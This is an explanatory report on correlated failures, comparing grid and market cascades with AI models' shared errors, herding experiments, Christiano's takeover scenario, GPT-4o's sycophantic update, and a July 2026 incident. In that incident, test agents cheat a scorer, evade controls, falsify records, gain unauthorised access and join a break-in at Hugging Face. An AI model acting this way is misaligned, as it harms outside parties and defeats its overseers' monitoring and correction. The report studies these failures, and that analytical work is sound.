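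Google used a phased restart on 20 October 2026, after one of the three zones in its London region lost power. Customers' work moved automatically to the other two zones and overloaded them, which spread the failure to the whole region. Power was back in the computer halls by 8:20, but engineers held traffic back until 11:45 while storage devices recovered from the sudden loss of power. They then readmitted it gradually, and the main services were available 26 minutes later. The region did not collapse again, which is consistent with the caution having worked, but nobody knows whether a faster restart would have failed.

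### What has to change during a pause

A pause in trading helps if buyers can use it. Buyers came back during or soon after the five-second pause in the E-mini in 2010, probably because fast programs and traders at their screens needed only a moment to see that futures were cheap. A fifteen-minute pause gives a broker time to telephone a client, but it is too short for Grossman's pension fund to turn its mortgages into cash. Money set aside beforehand, as in the backstop pools of cryptocurrency exchanges, can absorb forced sales without a pause.

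If no buyers can arrive during a halt, the same sellers remain when trading resumes. A second trigger set close to the first may then make them sell faster, as it probably did in China. But if traders use the halt to cancel orders, fewer sell orders may remain at the reopening.

Unlike in a trading halt, work often builds up while a computer service is interrupted, as the backlog of network settings did at AWS. Turning requests away prevents this, but users then have to come back later or do without.

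The length of the pause matters for the same reason. A market-wide halt in New York lasts 15 minutes whether or not buyers have appeared. AWS plans to limit incoming work in its network system based on queue length, so the restriction can last as long as the backlog.

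## Experiments on shared errors and herding among AI models

Buyers who step in during a trading halt have to judge the situation differently from the sellers. If firms on both sides consult the same few AI models, fewer may disagree with the sellers and buy. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated (Hansen and Lee, 2025, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*). A later version of the paper, under the same title, adds that a Bank of England committee raised concerns about market concentration in 2025 (Hansen and Lee, 2026). In a November 2025 speech, a Federal Reserve official said that AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

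The warning combines two claims, that the models are alike and that their likeness makes them act together under stress. Most of the evidence for both is about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in words.

### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Two good models often give the same answer because both are right. Suppose each answers 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 64 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 4 per cent. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option a third of the time. So they give the same answer about 65 per cent of the time by chance.

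Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. If *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, then

corrected agreement = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

The result is 0 for models whose mistakes are unrelated and 1 for models that always agree.

| Accuracy of each model | Same answer by chance | Same answer observed | Corrected agreement |
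|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 75% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 65% | 75% | 0.28 |

Both pairs in this invented example agree on three quarters of the questions, but the weaker models are much more alike. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near guess.

Goel and colleagues measured how much mistakes overlapped among 130 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The researchers do not know why, and they used only multiple-choice questions.

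Models can also agree more than unrelated mistakes would predict because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two models get every question right in the easy half of a test and 60 per cent right in the hard half, where their mistakes are unrelated. Each model's overall accuracy is 80 per cent, but their corrected agreement is still 0.15 because all their mistakes fall in the hard half. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend.

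*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which was how often two models gave the same answer to questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models agreed on an average of 60 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did accurate models from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

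Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may choose them more often. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on correct answers that are marked wrong. The two studies also overlap because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard, and most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. Together, the studies are good evidence that buying from a second developer gives less protection than it seems to, but they do not show how much less.

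Models that share blind spots are also less reliable at checking each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. CrowdStrike's validator missed the faulty rules of July 2024 for a similar reason.

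### Open-ended answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 requests that have no single right answer. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the paper reported 25 of the models in detail. To measure similarity, they used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers and compared the lists, with scores close to 1 for answers with similar meanings. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote exactly the same one.

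The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two independent answers would be. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two descriptions of the same phone case will share words and subject matter. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore scored pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

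Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated one of the requests, for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. About 80 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. The team found one dominant idea and many rare ones, so they dispute the original claim that the answers form two clusters. The dominant idea matters more for joint action than the number of clusters, because most copies would produce it if nobody asked for anything different. But different prompts reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that firms with the same model could still get different advice.

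Neither study collected answers from people. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett (2025), which found that on creative tasks, models' answers resemble each other much more than people's do.

### A more accurate algorithm with worse results

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can also do harm without any shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can end up worse off by sharing an algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

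In an invented example, two firms want to hire the one outstanding applicant in a pool, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A firm's own reviewers spot this applicant half the time, and an algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. If the first firm misses the applicant, the second firm's own reviewers still have a 50 per cent chance of spotting them. But if both firms use the algorithm, the second firm's chance after a miss is only 30 per cent, because the algorithm has already underrated the applicant once. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the applicant.

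| What the firm uses | Other firm uses its own reviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewers | 37.5% | 35% |
| The algorithm | 45% | 36% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both adopt it, each has a 36 per cent chance instead of 37.5 per cent, because the loss of an independent second opinion outweighs the gain in accuracy.

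The harm depends on how often the algorithm's second use succeeds. If it succeeded 40 per cent of the time, each firm's chance of success would rise to 38 per cent, and sharing would benefit the firms. Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated labour market, where models from 2024 ranked real résumés. By human ratings, firms hired the worst staff when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired the best staff with the latest model from each of five developers. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

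The effect on applicants was mixed too. If twenty firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When twenty different models ranked the résumés, about 20 per cent got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. But when the firms shared a single model, applicants who got offers tended to get several, so they ended up at firms they preferred. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the total loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare there.

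In both hiring and financial markets, a firm that chooses its model sensibly has no reason to consider the diversity that everyone else loses. But hiring markets lack the feedback of a financial crash, in which one firm's mistake forces another to act.

### Trading on private hints

Hansen and Lee tested whether language models follow the crowd by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals and published in 2009. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private hint about the asset's value, and the hint is right 70 per cent of the time. The trader also sees the earlier trades, then buys, sells or does nothing. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade. A trader *herds* by following the earlier trades regardless of the private hint.

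In the first version, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed to 0 or 100. In the second, the value has only a 15 per cent chance of changing. Traders with hints know when it has changed, but the market maker does not, so the price responds too slowly to their trades. The table shows how often traders followed their own hint.

| | Professionals | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Nova Pro |
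|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change certain | 46% | 61% | 37% | 71% | 98% | 38% |
| Change uncertain | 51% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |

The four models, from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, date from 2024 and early 2025, and the 2026 version still uses them. None of them herded, but the professionals herded in only about 5 or 6 per cent of their decisions, so the models had little room to do better. In the first version, two of the four models followed their hints less often than the professionals did, mostly because they acted on one kind of hint and did nothing when given the other.

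The models avoided herding partly because they made the mistake of ignoring what earlier trades revealed about other traders' hints. In one session of the second version, the earlier trades were four purchases, one sale and one decision not to trade, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to say what it would do with a bad hint. It calculated a value of 30 from the hint alone and chose to sell. But there were three more purchases than sales, and the bad hint cancels only one of those extra purchases. The other two give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, that the asset is worth 100. Its expected value is therefore about 84, or 83 after allowing for some random trades, so the profitable choice was to buy.

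When Hansen and Lee told the models how to make the most profitable decisions, herding rose from zero to 47 per cent of decisions. The share of decisions that followed the hint fell from 97 to 19 per cent, and the average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A trading firm would have an obvious reason to give the same instructions, so the main finding, that models herd less than people, is weak evidence about how firms' trading systems would behave.

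The design also leaves out the kind of similarity that worries regulators, as Hansen and Lee acknowledge. Each trader gets a separate hint, so if the asset is worth 100 and a hundred traders follow their hints, about 70 buy and 30 sell. If instead a hundred copies of a model read the same bad news, all of them may sell because of the news, without herding or paying attention to each other. The fund managers of 2007 may have begun selling in this way.

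One variation shows how a shared habit could become such a trigger. When a green hint meant good news and a red one bad news, the models followed their hints 99 per cent of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the figure fell to 51 per cent, although the instructions explained the colours in both cases. In a quarter of decisions after the swap, the models did the opposite of what both hints suggested. Models trained on similar text may share many such associations, which nobody would notice until an unusual input arrived.

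### Songs and runaway popularity

The largest experiment on copying used songs instead of shares. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran 12,960 copies of each, with varied personal profiles. One at a time, the copies saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some groups saw how many recommendations each song already had. The design follows Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs.

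Each model had eight separate groups of copies that saw recommendation counts with the songs in random order, and eight that saw the most recommended songs first. Different songs won in different groups, whereas the same songs should have done well in every group if the counts had no influence. For all 13 models, when the list put popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 copies predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to copies that saw no counts.

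On average, the counts moved the models' choices several times as far from their independent choices as they had moved people's. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices came closer to people's independent tastes, while the models' later choices did not consistently move closer or further away.

The comparison with people is rough, because people in 2006 listened to the songs, while the models read lyrics. The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all did the same task. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability copied less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of copying.

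Differences between the tasks could explain why this result seems to conflict with Hansen and Lee's. Their traders had a hint with a known accuracy, while a taste in lyrics is vague and easier to override. Buying an asset also raises its price, which discourages the next buyer, whereas a popular song costs no more than an unpopular one.

The song experiment suggests that more capable models copy each other less, which would weaken feedback. But the studies of shared errors suggest that these models also make more similar mistakes on their own, which would make a common trigger more dangerous. Greater ability may therefore reduce the risk from one route to joint failure while increasing the risk from the other. This reading is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks, and none measured both effects in the same models.

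### Markets made of models

Other researchers have let models trade with each other. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a market that often produces bubbles among human traders, who bid a share far above its known value and then sell in a rush. Model traders did not reliably produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's do. A survey, *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), describes markets that each had 20 copies of a single model, chosen from six models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

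The traders had the information they needed to calculate the share's value. The stable prices are therefore less reassuring, because in a crisis usually nobody knows what assets are worth. If every trader uses the same method, prices stay stable while the method works, but there may be no one to take the other side of a trade when it fails.

More recent work is less reassuring. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which includes experiments with Google's Gemini models, concludes that markets with model traders can behave in many different ways and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form. It also warns that models trying to maximise their earnings may make prices more volatile.

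Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market of language models and argues that researchers can use it to study what would have happened under other conditions. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used simulated markets to study programs that learn to trade by trial and error. According to Hansen and Lee, these programs came to coordinate their trades and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. They did not need to send each other messages, because each could learn from the results of its own trades. Such coordination is a different danger from a crash, but it shows that systems can learn to act together without anyone programming them to.

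### From similar answers to similar actions

Two models that make the same mistake in an exam may still trade differently, because a trade also depends on what the firm owns, how much it has borrowed and what it has told the model to do. In one of Hansen and Lee's variations, the models followed their hints 90 per cent of the time when told to act as a human, 67 per cent as a professional trader and 54 per cent as an automated adviser. Conversely, two models can write quite different reports that both advise selling. Measures of similar wording could therefore overstate or understate the risk.

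The laboratory markets also leave out most of what made the crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010 severe. In Hansen and Lee's market, one agent trades at a time, and no lender can force it to sell. The market maker always trades and changes the price by a fixed formula, so buyers can never run out. The design therefore removes forced selling from the branching ratio λ and fixes the effect of each trade on the price. Such an experiment can measure how a model reacts to other traders, but not whether those reactions would grow into a cascade.

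*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress. A direct test would give agents borrowed money, let buyers leave the market, and send all the agents the same bad news. Researchers could then compare markets where all agents use the same model with markets where they use several, and repeat each comparison with different instructions to the agents. The test would be cheap by the standards of financial research because the traders are software.

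## Field incidents with AI agents and the limits of the comparison

Claims about how AI agents would behave in a real crisis still rest mostly on argument, with a few incidents outside the laboratory to check them against.

### A failure without recovery

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a society in which automated systems run much of the economy, the police and the armed forces. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack exposes a few of these systems to conditions they were not trained for, and they start to fail. Their failures make the disturbance worse, which exposes more systems to such conditions. Frightened people also make mistakes, and eventually society cannot recover.

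Most of this story extends the ways automation already fails. Systems that work well in familiar conditions often fail in unfamiliar ones, and in power grids and markets, one failure can create the conditions for the next. Christiano accepts that the immediate damage might look much like any other breakdown of a complex, brittle system. But people would depend on these systems far more than on the ones that have failed so far.

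Correlated failures are more dangerous when people depend on the systems that fail. Suppose a hospital group uses AI for ten tasks, and its staff can still take over any three of them. On a bad day, each system has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that four or more systems fail together is about 0.1 per cent. If all ten run on the same model and fail together, that chance is 5 per cent. If the staff could still do all ten tasks, the hospitals would cope in either case.

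Christiano adds a claim that has no counterpart in relays or trading programs. Some AI systems might come to seek influence, that is, act to extend their own control over money, institutions or weapons. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that sought influence and understood its situation would score well, because being useful is a good way to gain responsibility. Choosing the systems that seem most trustworthy would then favour those best at appearing trustworthy. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes the outcome more likely. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system might settle on roughly the intended behaviour before it was capable of anything more cunning.

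Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as people could take back control. Once people could no longer recover from a joint failure, all these systems would have a reason to stop cooperating at about the same time, even though nobody had set that threshold.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described two obstacles to reversing course after people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from trying to reverse course. Blackouts and software outages are evidence about how much people depend on automated systems, but not about whether AI systems would resist attempts to stop relying on them.

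In the discussion under the essay, Richard Ngo argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once, which might be impossible to recover from but is unlikely without strong coordination. Wei Dai replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the same period without much coordination. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult among systems about as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries. His objection applies to systems that seek influence, not to the ordinary cascade.

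A later commenter complained that the essay doesn't make clear what the failing systems do or which shocks people could recover from. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to test the claim. Christiano wrote that any precise picture of catastrophe was bound to be unlikely, and he said in the discussion that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe.

### One update for every user

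On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to The Decoder (2025), one cause was that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings. The company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. Free users had it back by the next day, and paying users were due to follow within hours.

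Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, likened OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a software outage. The incident resembled a faulty update because a single change by OpenAI was the common trigger for users' problems, and no user's conversation made anyone else's worse. Recovery was easier than after the CrowdStrike outage because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so nobody had to repair users' computers.

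The fault in OpenAI's update took longer to notice than CrowdStrike's because a flattering answer can pass for a good one, while a crashed computer is obvious. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, and OpenAI began its rollback after about three days. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) gives ChatGPT 500 million active users at the time. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 of them made a rash decision because of the update, that would be 50,000 people, and restoring the old model would not undo their decisions.

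### Agents that joined an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

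OpenAI invited investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

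No outside shock set this off. The agents had impossible tasks and a mistaken belief in common. Many had obtained the answers by cheating, and a published paper on the test led them to expect that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

On 11 July, the share of agents active on the message board who joined the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. This does not mean that nine in ten copies of a model will join an attack, because most agents on the board had reached it while looking for a way around a task they could not solve. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI had launched.

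The agents' joint action came partly from their similarity and partly from communication. Another group of agents had started a separate board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that founded the main board did not know about it. Similar agents with similar problems had arrived at the same idea independently. The attack, however, spread through messages, because most agents relied on access that a few others had found and shared.

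The result was a break-in rather than a collapse. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. On 4 July, heavy use by agents took down OpenAI's shared internal service, a smaller event but the closest to the earlier episodes in this history.

It is unclear how far the attack would have gone without interruption. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including the eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the main coordinators. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

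The investigation had limits too. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators spent six days on the company's premises and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They could not rule out that these copies had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why agents joined.

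### Six differences

Relays, trading programs and security software are *rule-based systems*, whose responses people wrote in advance. A *learned agent* is an AI system that acts through tools and whose behaviour comes from training. The table compares the two kinds of system on six points.

| Rule-based system | Learned agent | Effect on the danger | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at a fixed threshold | Responds differently in different contexts | Lower, if the contexts differ | Moderate |
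| Affects others through a price or a voltage | Can also send messages | Higher | Strong, but mainly from one incident |
| Follows a rule that people can inspect | Has behaviour that people know only from samples | Higher | Strong |
| Trips or crashes visibly | Can produce plausible wrong output | Higher | Fairly strong |
| Is indifferent to repair | Might work around it | Higher | Moderate for evading controls, weak for resisting shutdown |
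| Keeps to its rule during a cascade | Could notice the cascade and hold back | Lower | Weak |

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Copies of one model can therefore behave very differently, and firms that give them different instructions may get some of the protection that German engineers got from spreading the thresholds of solar inverters. The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI and describes a possible drop, not an average one.

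If standard instructions keep millions of copies behaving properly, an error in those instructions could also affect all of them at once. The agents' contexts can also become more alike during an incident. In July the agents began with different tasks, but once they started reading the same message board, other agents' posts influenced their reasoning.

**Communication.** Traders can infer from a falling price that others are selling, but AI agents can also send each other a working method. Suppose 500 agents each have an independent 1 in 500 chance of finding a way into a system. If they work separately, one gets in on average. If they share what they find, all 500 can get in as long as at least one succeeds. The chance of that is 63 per cent, so the average rises to about 316.

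Wijk and colleagues found that the agents divided and assigned work and developed signals for asking others to wait. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Agents often understood messages that looked too terse to follow, perhaps because copies of a model have much in common. This weakens Ngo's objection, since copies may need less explicit coordination than world leaders. However, the agents got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to pause.

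Agents can use messages to stop a harmful action as well as spread it. After one agent ran an experiment that apparently ended that agent's run permanently, others warned everyone not to repeat it, and the agents became more cautious about such experiments. On balance, communication made the July incident worse, but agents with better judgement might use communication to prevent harm.

German engineers could predict the 50.2 Hz problem because the threshold was in a published rule. No published rule specifies what a learned agent will do, so developers run it many times and count the failures. If 3,000 independent trials produce none, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million uses a day would produce about 1,000 failures. The trials must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a crisis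 that has not happened yet.

The contrast is weaker in practice than in theory. NERC learned of the data centres' counting rule only by asking their owners, and many protection settings in Spain differed from the requirements. But someone could have read those settings before the event. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of incidents with AI agents to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. The July investigation covered neither question.

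A learned agent is easier to study than a person in one respect, because researchers can put copies of a model through the same situation many times and change one detail at a time. Nobody could do that with the fund managers of 2007. But researchers need access to the model, and OpenAI had withdrawn the research model from use before the investigators arrived.

**Visibility.** When a relay trips, it disconnects a line, and equipment at both ends records the time. The GPT-4o update produced no such event. A staged release might also have missed the problem, because the first users would have had to notice a change in tone or the company would have had to measure it. In the July incident, investigators found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records examined. The known falsifications were small, obvious experiments, but larger ones might have been harder to detect.

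Rule-based systems can also fail unnoticed, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did in 2003. Some of the July activity was not hard to detect with the right tools. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made that judgement in hindsight and has an interest in showing that the problem is manageable.

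After a repair, agents may find another way to do what it was meant to stop. A technician who deletes a faulty file from a computer does not face this problem. The outage of 4 July wiped an earlier message board. OpenAI then rebuilt its shared service and resumed its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a different way to leave messages. The research model had gone through part of its training while agents were already using such boards, so it still had the habit of leaving messages after the old ones were gone.

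This is good evidence that agents can work around a control that blocks a task, but much weaker evidence that they would resist repair or shutdown for its own sake. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one told the others that the route no longer worked. The agents that tried to falsify their records seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but the outside investigators did not examine that period. Neither the attack nor the GPT-4o update shows the kind of system Christiano described, which behaves well until people can no longer recover.

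A portfolio insurance program in 1987 could not consider whether its selling was making the crash worse, though some of the managers who used one did. A learned agent might be able to. OpenAI reports that some agents refused to join the July attack because they considered it unethical, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One agent paused over this, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

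Holding back can also be the wrong response. In May 2010, some firms' programs stopped trading, which left fewer buyers for the shares on sale. An agent would have to know whether acting or holding back would reduce the pressure, and copies of one model might all reach the same wrong conclusion. No agent in either incident had to make this choice in a falling market or on a failing grid.

### What carries over

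The closest match to identical relay settings is *shared weights*, the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour. Every copy of a model has the same tendencies and weaknesses, although context affects whether they appear. Models from other developers may share some of them.

Shared providers create a common point of failure even if the models never give the same answers, as with the Gemini outage of February 2026. Christiano's scenario adds the possibility that customers will no longer be able to do the work themselves. Similarity tests on models cannot measure how quickly that is happening.

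The comparison holds best for *simultaneous updates*, because the GPT-4o case closely resembled an ordinary software fault. According to Willison, GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so there are regular opportunities for such faults. A provider can release a model in stages and keep the previous version ready, as with other software. It also has to decide in advance which changes in behaviour count as a fault.

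Agents can also act faster than people can supervise them. In the first three hours after the main message board opened, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. Reading them at one every ten seconds would have taken more than three hours, and reading all 70,000 messages and files at that rate would have taken about eight days without a break. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been fast enough in July, but too slow for a collapse like that of the Iberian grid, which took 27 seconds.

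Speed was only part of the problem in July. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff followed up an alert and found agents using the shared service as a message board. OpenAI says its on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. Like the fund managers of August 2007, OpenAI's staff had time to act but misjudged the situation.

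OpenAI aims to eventually shut down agents automatically in severe cases. This would remove the delay, but many agents would then share the same shutdown threshold. If they were doing work that people could no longer take over, a false alarm could stop all of it at once, much as a brief dip in voltage made thousands of data centre power supplies switch to backup together.
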